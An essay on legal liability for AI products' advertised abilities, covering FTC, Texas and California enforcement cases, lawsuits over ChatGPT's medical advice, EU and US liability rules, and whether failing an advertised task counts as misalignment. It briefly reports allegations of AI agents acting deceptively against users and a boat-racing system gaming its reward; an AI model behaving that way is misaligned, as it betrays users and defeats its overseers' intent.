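A company can be liable under a warranty but not for deception, or the reverse. Suppose it tests its tax assistant carefully, truthfully advertises a 2% error rate and promises to pay for any mistake. It has deceived nobody, but it owes money to each customer with a wrong return. If it instead advertises an accuracy rate without testing and happens to be right, the FTC has a case even though no customer has a warranty claim.

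### A lawyer that nobody had tested

DoNotPay, a London company, sold American consumers a subscription that at one point cost $36 every two months. It called its chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised that customers could use it to sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website featured a quotation that compared the chatbot favourably with human lawyers, apparently from the *Los Angeles Times* but actually from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young writers.

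According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, a victim of assault who wanted to sue could enter only a short phrase about the incident. If she added questions or concerns at the end, the chatbot thanked her and told her how to update her personal details. The service then produced half a page containing her phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a lawsuit could be costly. Other subscribers complained that its documents were not fit for use.

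The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service worked like a human lawyer. Employees had not checked the quality of most of its legal documents and advice, and the company had hired no lawyers to do so. The service relied partly on OpenAI's ChatGPT, but none of its technology had been trained comprehensively on current American law. The FTC also alleged that another feature could not do what DoNotPay claimed, which was to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address.

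DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order, which the FTC (2025) approved unanimously, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars DoNotPay from claiming that any of its online services works like a human lawyer or any other professional unless it has competent and reliable evidence.

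An enforceable order was probably necessary. In January 2022, DoNotPay's chief executive promised the State Bar of California that the company would stop using the phrase "world's first robot lawyer", but the FTC found the phrase in app stores in November 2023.

### Two accuracy figures

The FTC showed mainly that DoNotPay had no evidence for its broad claim. Numerical claims are easier to test. Workado sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) that the model behind the tool was trained only for academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. On non-academic text written by AI, the model was right about 53% of the time.

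An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". Whether that is accurate depends on how often the tool mislabeled human writing. If it caught 53% of AI texts and almost never labeled human writing as AI, it would be considerably better than a coin toss, though still far from 98% accurate.

The tax company would repeat Workado's mistake if it advertised its small-business product with a score from *TaxCalcBench*, which covers only personal returns.

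The FTC finalized its order against Workado on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025). Workado must have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detection products work, keep that evidence, and email eligible customers about the settlement. The FTC's analysis also lists a requirement to post a description of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. None of these provisions requires a payment, but each later violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

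The evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". The timeliness requirement is hard to meet for AI products because a company that replaces its model may no longer have current evidence about what it sells. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing and will probably require information about a model's training as well as its testing.

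Pieces Technologies advertised a much bolder figure, a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which led to a settlement in Texas. The company sold hospitals a system that summarised patients' condition and treatment for staff. According to the Texas Attorney General's Office, at least four major hospitals in the state were giving Pieces patient data in real time.

To support such a rate with 95% confidence, Pieces would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. If each check took a clinician five minutes, that would take 25,000 hours.

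The figure also means little until the company explains what it counted. If it counted errors per summary, a hospital that produces 100,000 summaries should expect fewer than one severe error. If it counted errors per sentence, and each summary has 20 sentences, the same rate would allow up to 20. A narrow definition of "severe" could exclude many more mistakes that doctors would want to know about.

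Texas did not prove in court that Pieces' stated hallucination rate was false. Its investigators called the figure "likely inaccurate" and alleged that Pieces may have violated the state's consumer protection law, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. In a press release, the attorney general's office went further and said it had found the company's claims deceptive. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the release misrepresented the agreement and that the company had stated its rate accurately and "vigorously denies any wrongdoing".

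The parties filed the settlement in a Texas court in August 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024), and it lasts five years. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), whenever Pieces advertises a measure of its AI's output, it must define the measure and explain the calculation. It can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the claim.

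This remedy is useful for AI products because one term can refer to very different measurements, as "hallucination rate" did in the two conflicting figures for GPT-6 Astra.

### Names that promise too much

A product's name can mislead people even without a numerical claim. Tesla's Autopilot can steer within a lane, accelerate and brake on highways, and its Full Self-Driving feature can also change lanes and obey traffic signals in cities. Drivers had to supervise the cars throughout. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, objected to both names and to a sentence on Tesla's website about a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

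Unlike DoNotPay, Workado and Pieces, Tesla fought its case at a hearing, so there are findings and not only allegations. After five days of evidence in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that the names were misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the judge's findings in December but reduced the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month.

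Tesla could comply by dropping the name "Autopilot" or by confirming that its cars could drive without a human monitoring them, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Tesla had already renamed its other feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and by February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend Tesla's licences.

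Tesla also asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*), so the findings may not be final. Tesla argued that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that the car was not autonomous. It also complained that the DMV had called no consumer witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor (KFI AM 640, 2026, *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute*).

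The missing witnesses would not defeat a case under the FTC's standard, which requires only that a claim be likely to mislead and accepts expert opinion as evidence. The court need not follow the FTC, though, because the DMV was enforcing California law. The argument about warnings is stronger. In a 1976 case over the slogan "Instant Tax Refund", a federal appeals court rejected the FTC's view that no added explanation could stop the slogan from misleading people. But a warning works best when customers cannot miss it, as with the word "Supervised" in the product's name. A statement in the owner's manual reaches only people who read the manual.

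Tesla's private customers had a harder time than the DMV, which did not have to prove who had read the company's statements. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers pursue their self-driving claims as class actions. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website.

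### What the orders leave alone

None of the agencies asked whether a product failed because it lacked an ability or because it had the ability and did something else. When they mentioned inability, they used it against the seller. The FTC alleged that Workado's model was "incapable" of 98% accuracy for its intended purpose, and the DMV stressed that Tesla's cars could not drive themselves when Tesla advertised them and still couldn't in 2025.

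An alignment researcher might ask whether ChatGPT could have written the assault victim a much better letter if DoNotPay had asked her more questions and passed on the answers. If so, the failure would be more like variant (b), where the assistant guesses a figure it could have calculated, than variant (a), where it cannot apply the tax rule. The FTC had no reason to find out, because DoNotPay had claimed that its service worked like a lawyer without checking whether it did, and that was a violation either way.

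These cases are about a company's claims, so the company can usually comply by claiming less. Tesla, for example, dropped the name "Autopilot", which did not make its cars better at driving. Two advocacy groups wanted the FTC to go further with DoNotPay. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for clear warnings that the legal advice might be inaccurate and for an explanation of how the AI worked. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for audits before release and throughout the product's life, and for similar independent audits from the developer of DoNotPay's AI system.

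In its replies to comments on *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), the FTC refused to order testing and auditing as such, because DoNotPay already had to have reliable evidence before making claims. This is a reasonable answer for a company that wants to keep advertising a "robot lawyer". But if DoNotPay replaced that phrase with "your friend in tough times", the duty to have evidence would largely disappear, although customers might use the chatbot as before. The FTC could still argue that selling a legal chatbot implies that it is fit for legal work. None of the four matters above tested that argument, since each was about words the company had chosen.

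Some commissioners wanted the FTC to police deceptive claims about AI without regulating AI itself. Andrew Ferguson, who voted for the DoNotPay complaint, wrote in his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that the FTC was holding AI companies to the same standards of honesty as every other industry, and that Congress had not given it power to regulate AI as such. In the statement that the FTC (2024) published with its notice of the settlement, he also said he had no objection to a company that would "honestly advertise a system that provides something less" than a lawyer.

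On the same day, Ferguson dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews. The FTC objected that people could use the tool to write fake reviews, not that it wrote them badly. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set aside the Rytr order. Under the same chairman, the FTC brought and finalised the Workado case with no votes against, so the Rytr reversal doesn't suggest that companies may now exaggerate what their AI can do.

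### Cases against OpenAI

The next cases are about much broader claims. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe, especially for children. They also allege that it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Florida had sued in June over similar concerns, and Texas sued later in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The states still have to prove all these allegations.

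"Trustworthy and reliable" is harder to test than "98% accurate". OpenAI could argue that the phrase is puffing, and that its terms of use tell people to check ChatGPT's output. The states could answer, as the FTC did about the "electronic miracle", that people take vague praise more seriously when a company surrounds it with specific claims. Their chances may depend on what else OpenAI said about accuracy alongside the phrase.

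The harms the states describe include failures that alignment researchers would put in different categories. Poor tax advice, one of the states' examples of financial harm, might come from a lack of ability. The states also complain of AI agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively against the user's intention, which is much closer to misalignment in the narrow sense. For the deception claims, both kinds of failure serve as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

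At the federal level, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena demands information without accusing the recipient of a violation, and an investigation can end without a case.

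## Who answers when a deployer gives a general-purpose model a specific job?

The tax assistant has one advertised job, so a court can work out what it should have done. A general chatbot is harder to judge because it will attempt almost anything. The implied warranty of merchantability covers a product's ordinary purpose, and nobody has settled what that is for ChatGPT. If it is "answering questions", one terrible answer among millions looks minor. QVC hoped for a similar result when it described the purpose of its turkey pan as "cooking". If the ordinary purpose includes everything people ask for, OpenAI would be warranting that ChatGPT is fit to serve every user as a doctor, lawyer and tax preparer.

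### Is ChatGPT for medical advice?

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports on another suit, in which David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He was later hospitalized with mental health problems. In a third suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI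 Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The plaintiffs still have to prove their claims.

The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of giving medical advice without a licence. This theory avoids the puzzle about ordinary purpose because it depends on what ChatGPT did in a conversation, not on what OpenAI sold it for. It fits some allegations better than others. Writing a dosing schedule for a particular patient is much closer to a doctor's work than giving a general description of a drug, which anyone can find in a reference book.

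OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals. It gave the same warning when it launched GPT-5, while promoting the model for health questions. That promotion is too vague to count as a promise that any particular answer will be right, but it is good evidence that answering health questions is one of ChatGPT's purposes.

The warning is also a weak defence against the harm Winters alleges. It is a general notice that the product does not replace doctors, but if he is right, ChatGPT's specific answers persuaded him not to see one.

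### Regulators start with the maker's claims

Under American law, whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on whether its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers this intention from the product's labels, advertising, design and distribution. The same language model could therefore be a medical device in an app that sells dosing advice but not in one that sells recipes.

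A disclaimer is evidence of what the maker intended, but the FDA can weigh it against everything else the maker said and did. However, if a device is already lawfully on sale, the FDA does not infer a new intended use merely because the maker knows that doctors use it for another purpose.

The EU AI Act also relies on what the provider says a system is for. That purpose largely determines whether the system is "high-risk", a category that includes screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit, but not preparing taxes. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that give its intended purpose, its measured accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. The bakery owner would find those instructions useful, but the Act doesn't require them for a tax assistant.

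Under Article 25, a business becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the bakery owner uses the tax assistant to rank 30 job applicants, then on a literal reading she becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with duties to test and document it. That seems harsh for a single misuse. The rule makes much more sense for a company that builds a recruitment product on a general-purpose model.

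After such a change, the original provider must give the new provider information and technical access. It is exempt if it had clearly specified, for example in the documentation, that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

These duties do not apply yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, notes that a recent package of amendments delayed a core part of the Act. According to The National Law Review, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

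### The plastic in the jaw implant

American courts have considered how far a supplier is responsible for a use its customer chose. In 1966 Charles Homsy, an engineer at the chemical company Du Pont, proposed that the company develop plastics for use inside the body. His managers refused, mainly because of the potential liability. Homsy moved to a hospital in Houston and began buying Teflon, the plastic on non-stick pans, from his former employer.

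In 1967, Du Pont told the hospital in a letter that Teflon "is not made for medical use". The company had not done the long-term studies that surgical use would require, and it described published research that suggested a danger. It would supply Teflon only if the hospital accepted full responsibility for the consequences, and a hospital representative signed the letter.

Homsy mixed the Teflon with carbon fibres and other materials in a seven-step process. He called the result Proplast and founded a company, Vitek, to make implants from it. The early ones apparently worked well, and the FDA cited successful use in 97% of 394 cases of facial surgery. In 1983 the agency let Vitek sell a Proplast implant for the jaw joint. Many of these implants deteriorated inside patients, and lawsuits drove Vitek into bankruptcy. Three patients then sued Du Pont.

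In *Lamontagne v. E.I. Du Pont De Nemours & Company, Inc* (Kearse, 1994), the Second Circuit ruled for Du Pont because the patients had not shown that it owed them a duty. The trial judge had found that Du Pont neither knew nor should have known that the implant was unreasonably dangerous, and that it had adequately disclaimed any warranty that Teflon was suitable for implants. In the trial court, *Lamontagne v. EI Du Pont De Nemours and Co* (District of Connecticut, 1993), Du Pont argued that a seller of bulk material has no duty to ensure the safety of a product that another company designed, made, tested and sold. The Ninth Circuit also ruled for Du Pont over these implants in *Anguiano v. E.I. Du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1995), because the plaintiffs had too little evidence that the company knew of the hazards.

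Du Pont's disclaimer was much better than a typical "as is" clause. The company referred to the customer's actual plan, explained which tests were missing and required a signature before the sale. The patients never saw the disclaimer, but the people who had chosen the purpose learned from it what they would have to find out for themselves. A model's developer could write a similar letter to the tax company: "We have tested this model on personal returns but not on business returns, and you are responsible for testing it on those."

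### How a model differs from Teflon

The comparison is too favorable to AI developers in several ways. Teflon became an implant only after Homsy had processed it and Vitek had designed a product. A language model may be able to do almost the whole job when the deployer first gets access to it, and some deployers add little more than a prompt and their branding.

Du Pont also lost control of its plastic once it had shipped it, whereas developers often run the model on their own computers and can change it, restrict it or switch it off while the deployer's customers are using it. Developers can also learn more than Du Pont could about what happens in use. In 1984 a Du Pont employee returned from a surgeons' conference with mixed reports about Proplast, from one speaker's view that current implants "simply do not do the job" to a study in which 93% of patients improved. A developer can often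 see how people use its model from the requests it processes, although privacy agreements may limit what its staff can read.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that Du Pont discouraged surgical use of its material, whereas AI developers publish their models' scores on medical, legal and financial tests, partly to attract companies that want to build products for those fields. A developer that promotes its model for tax work has a weaker claim to be a mere supplier of material, even if the deployer wrote the final advertisement.

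Still, the analogy holds in one respect, because the developer can't test its model for every business that might use it, and only the tax company knows what kinds of tax return its customers will upload.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has made both companies answerable to an injured person. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product, including software used online, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness.

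Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally covered products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to December 8, so the new rules cover products placed on the market from December 9. Older products stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

EU countries have to put the Directive into national law, and until a country does, an injured person usually can't rely on the Directive to sue a company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve other countries had drafts. Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

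A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it and what its intended users need. Foreseeable use includes lawful, easily predicted behaviour, even if the instructions advise against it. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a company cannot escape liability by listing every possible side effect. It also cannot exclude liability to an injured person by contract.

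These rules would help somebody in Winters's position if a European court treated a chatbot's bad answer as a defect in software. A court might not, because the Directive excludes information as such. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed a dangerous health tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's answer is like that tip. An injured user could reply that software produced the answer, and that under the Directive a manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product it designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour. The user seems to have the better argument, because a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, can work out a dose for one person.

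The bakery owner would get nothing, because the Directive tests whether a product is safe, not whether it is fit for use, and covers injuries, property damage and data loss but not purely financial loss. It also excludes property that people use only for work and data that they use even partly for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that in October JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the resulting losses themselves, and the Directive doesn't change that.

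Some members of the European Parliament want broader rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Stanciuc reports, Socialists and Greens called for its return or for a new liability act, while the centre-right thought the AI Act was enough. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes. Product liability law already covers exploding chargers, so the comparison is a poor argument for a new act, and a wrong figure on a tax return would have been a better example.

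Under the Directive, a company that puts its name on a product counts as its manufacturer, so the seller of an AI assistant is liable even if another firm trained the model. The model's developer is also liable if the model is a defective component that made the product defective. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies then divide the cost. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the assistant's design or the deployer's instructions. The user's carelessness can reduce the award, but a third party's involvement cannot.

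The injured person doesn't always have to prove why the system failed. The court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect is likely, and the company then has to disprove it. This avoids much of the difficulty an expert would have in showing whether the model was unable to do a task or was able to but didn't.

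A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. It has no general defence on the grounds that nobody could have fixed the defect. If a company knows that its medical AI assistant gets some doses wrong, it can't excuse those errors by proving that every other model makes them too.

### The AI LEAD Act

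U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed a federal product liability law for AI, the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, 2025). It would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, unreasonably dangerous defects, or harm caused by a system not matching an express warranty. The bill covers harm to businesses as well as consumers.

A deployer would become liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, or if it caused the harm by intentionally using the system contrary to its intended use. It would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or outside the court's reach. Otherwise, the court would dismiss the deployer from a case in which a solvent developer was already a defendant.

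This arrangement works well if a business uses a faulty model as its developer intended. It works less well if the deployer's own advertising caused the problem, because the bill's warranty clause covers only a developer's promises. The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (Durbin and Hawley) defines a developer broadly as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system. The tax company might qualify because it produces the assistant, even though it did not train the model. But a reseller that changed only the slogan could claim that it had modified nothing, leaving the developer to defend a promise it never made. The owner could still use state warranty law, which the bill would replace only where the two conflict.

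The Senate has not voted on the bill. It was still with the Judiciary Committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A duty for whoever names the purpose

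These laws suggest a simple rule for products like the tax assistant. Whoever tells users what job a system does should have four duties:

- test the system on that job, using cases like the ones its users will bring
- publish the measured performance
- warn users about specific limits
- keep the system up to the claim for as long as it sells the product

Parts of this rule already exist. The FTC expects advertisers to have evidence for their claims before they publish them, Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires accuracy figures for high-risk systems, and EU consumer law requires sellers to keep a subscription consistent with its description. The rule would combine these duties and extend them to low-risk products and business customers.

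The tax company has the duties because it names its assistant's purpose. A developer that offers a general model and makes no claim about tax has no duty to test it on tax returns. It should still report honestly what it has and has not tested, as Du Pont did. If the developer promotes the model for tax, it also names the purpose and has the same duties.

OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. It named a purpose when it promoted GPT-5 for health questions, so under this rule it would have to measure how ChatGPT handles ordinary people's health questions and publish the results. It would not have to guarantee every answer. The tests should include urgent symptoms like those Winters describes, where the most important thing is often to send the person to a doctor.

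### Who pays for 500 wrong returns?

Suppose the tax company advertises that 99 of every 100 returns will be correct, but the assistant gets only 94 right. If 10,000 users file one return each, they should expect 100 wrong returns but get 600. At the earlier figure of $1,500 per error, the 500 extra errors cost users $750,000, an average of $75 per user.

Nobody can identify which 500 of the 600 errors are the excess ones, so each affected user has a five-in-six chance that hers is one of them. If a court required each user to show that the broken promise more likely than not caused her loss, all 600 would succeed, and the company would pay $900,000. But if the assistant had got 98.5% right, there would have been 150 errors, only 50 of them excess. Each affected user's chance would be one in three, and none would recover anything. A fairer method is to pay every affected user the same fraction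 of her loss. In the original example, the 600 users would get $1,250 each, for a total of $750,000, which equals the loss from the 500 excess errors.

The company could have discovered the problem with a small test of 200 returns. It should expect two errors at the advertised rate and 12 at the real one. The chance of seeing four or fewer at the real rate is under 1%.

The table divides the 500 excess errors under four sets of facts. The numbers show who should finally bear the cost.

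| What happened | Developer | Deployer | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer made up the 99% figure | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| The developer promised the deployer 99% on small-business returns, and the deployer repeated the figure without testing it | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| The developer replaced the model without notice, and the deployer had stopped checking returns | 125 | 375 | 0 |
| The deployer made up the figure, but 80 errors arose because users left out income the assistant had asked for | 0 | 420 | 80 |

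The equal split in the second row is a judgment call. The developer made a false promise about its model, but the deployer could have exposed it by testing the model on 200 returns. If the deployer had run a proper test that missed the problem by chance, the developer should bear all 500.

In the third row, the assistant gets 99% of the first 4,000 returns right. The developer then replaces the model, and the remaining 6,000 returns contain 560 errors instead of the promised 60, an excess of 500. Even modest spot checks should reveal this within 1,500 returns, since a sample of 100 would contain about nine errors instead of one. The developer should bear the 125 excess errors made up to that point. The deployer should bear the other 375, because it kept selling a product it should have been checking. If the developer had announced the change in advance and offered time to test, the deployer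 should bear all 500.

Users are responsible for a loss only if they failed to do something they were able to do. The bakery owner can be responsible for leaving out some of her income, because she knows what she earned, but not for failing to notice that the model used the wrong tax rule, because she bought the assistant to apply the rules for her.

The deployer should first pay users for all losses except those caused by the users' own mistakes, and then recover the developer's share. The owner knows who made the promise, but she can't find out whether the developer replaced the model in March. The Product Liability Directive treats injuries this way, except that it also lets the injured person claim directly from the developer. The arrangement is fair to the deployer only if it can recover the money. In the second row, the developer owes $375,000, but a cap in its contract could reduce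 that to a few months' fees. The AI LEAD Act would ban contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

Whether the model could have done better affects how the developer and the deployer divide the cost, but not the users' claims. Suppose 300 of the excess errors would disappear if the assistant made the model write and run a program, the method that worked well for GPT-6 in the tests by Han and colleagues. If the developer had documented the method, the deployer has no excuse for ignoring it. If the developer knew about the method but didn't disclose it, and recommended direct answers for tax work, the deployer has a good argument for passing some of the cost to the developer.

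### Will sellers retreat into vagueness?

If specific claims create duties, a company may stop making them. The tax company could rename its product "a friendly helper for your paperwork" and let customers find out for themselves that it produces tax returns. This would be partly an improvement, because a company that doesn't know how accurate its assistant is shouldn't advertise 99% accuracy, and customers might reasonably pay less for a product with a vaguer description. But many customers would use the renamed product exactly as before, with less information about its accuracy.

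The rule therefore can't depend only on the words in an advertisement. Under the AI LEAD Act, if a developer doesn't specify an intended use, a court would infer one from the system's target market and how the developer distributes it. The FDA and European courts can also consider a product's design. An assistant that asks for a year of business records, fills in tax forms and has a "File" button is intended for filing taxes, whatever it is called.

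This works for specialised products but much less well for general chatbots, because a plain text box shows almost nothing about what they are for. If every common use counted as an intended one, a company would have to test for everything its users tried. The FDA does not treat a new use as intended solely because a company knows about it, and that limit is sensible here too. A company should have the full set of duties only for the uses of a general chatbot that it promotes or builds features for. For other foreseeable uses that could seriously injure someone, it should at least make the chatbot tell users what it can't reliably do and send urgent cases elsewhere. A drawback of this rule is that some companies that are vague about what their chatbots are for would still escape most of the duties.

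### Will useful tools disappear?

Fear of liability can stop a company from entering a market, as it did with Du Pont. Its managers expected only a small profit from implants, and medical lawsuits could have cost far more. The later cases made suppliers even more cautious, although Du Pont won these two. Some companies stopped selling materials to implant makers, and in 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects most such suppliers from lawsuits over finished implants.

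Developers of general models could react in the same way and forbid all medical or tax use. The rule gives them less reason to, because a developer that has not promoted its model for a job has no duty to guarantee the results. The European Product Liability Directive makes similar allowances. It does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a business, and it lets a manufacturer agree not to recover liability costs from a small software company whose component it uses.

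The rule also doesn't require a tool to be very accurate. If the tax company had advertised 94% accuracy, there would be no excess errors and it would owe nothing under this scheme. A law that punished every error could lead the company to withdraw the assistant. If the same 10,000 owners would get only 90% of their returns right by themselves, withdrawing it would produce 400 more wrong returns. Punishing only the shortfall from the advertised accuracy lets the company sell an imperfect tool, provided it is honest about how accurate the tool is.

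Testing still costs money, and small companies would have to spend more per customer. If an accountant charges $100 to check a return, a test of 200 returns costs $20,000. That is $2 per customer for a company with 10,000 customers and $200 per customer for one with 100. Until the smaller company can afford the test, it might have to sell its assistant as an untested trial that only drafts returns for an accountant to check. Some good products would reach the bakery owner later, but she would know whether anyone had tested them on returns like hers.

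## Should failing at an advertised task be called misalignment?

If the tax assistant gets the bakery's return wrong, the company has broken its promise, whatever anyone calls the failure. But the name affects which engineers fix the assistant, which incidents a company reports, and which research people count as safety research.

Alignment is a relation between two things, as Jha and colleagues point out, so anyone who uses the word has to say what they want to align and with what. In variant (a), the model cannot apply the tax rule. People who would call this misalignment are thinking of the whole product, including what its seller says about it, while those who wouldn't are thinking of the model's aims.

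### Contracts with gaps

One argument for the wider use starts from contract law. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function, which scores its behaviour during training, to a contract between an employer and a worker. An ideal contract would specify what the worker earns for every action in every situation. Nobody can write that contract, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and a court may have no way to check what happened. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

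Incomplete human contracts still work because courts and customs fill the gaps with implied terms. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't mention quality, but neither side intends the buyer to pay for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, somebody puts a vase in its path. The reward function doesn't include vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract pays only for boxes would walk around it, because she knows that if she breaks it she could lose money, her job or her reputation. They conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will have to draw on outside norms like these.

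This reasoning could easily be extended to call variant (a) misalignment. Merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose are also implied terms, and the rotten peas example is already close to a merchantability case. If an aligned system keeps the whole contract, including its unwritten terms, then a tax assistant that can't do taxes breaks the contract just as much as the robot does when it breaks the vase.

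Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't take that step. They call an AI system misaligned when the reward function it uses to choose its behaviour differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. This description fits a mover who walks straight through the vase because nobody pays her to avoid it, but not one who trips while trying to go around it.

The analogy also involves two different contracts. In the example with the boxes, the implied terms bind the mover, who corresponds to the AI system. In the sale of peas, they bind the seller, who corresponds to the company, while the AI system corresponds to the peas. So if the tax assistant is unfit for its job, the analogy supports criticising the company more than the model.

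*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) later applied the same idea to language models, arguing that a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pair of request and answer, which is not feasible. The description "Prepares and files small-business tax returns" specifies far less than that.

### The standards of a job

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) support the wider use more directly in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that each AI system should be aligned with the standards appropriate to its role rather than with people's preferences, which change over time, conflict with each other and depend on what other people want. A specialised system would be aligned with the standards of its task, and a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. They think much current training already works this way, because people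 who rate a model's answers mostly judge how well an answer follows the instructions, not how much they personally want it.

The company gave the bakery's assistant the role of a tax preparer. A good tax preparer knows the rules, so an assistant that doesn't know them falls short of the role's standards.

This approach also avoids the hindsight problem that Großmann raises about judging alignment by outcomes. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If Transformers later caused severe harm, anyone who judged by outcomes would have to call the system misaligned in retrospect. Judging a system by its advertised job doesn't require hindsight, because the company sets that job before anything goes wrong.

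Grietzer's (2024) essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, gives a reason to look at the whole product as well. It argues that what matters is how the model, its training, the prompts and plugins around it, the interface and its users' habits work together. A well-meaning model cannot file a tax return through a "File" button that nobody has connected to the tax authority.

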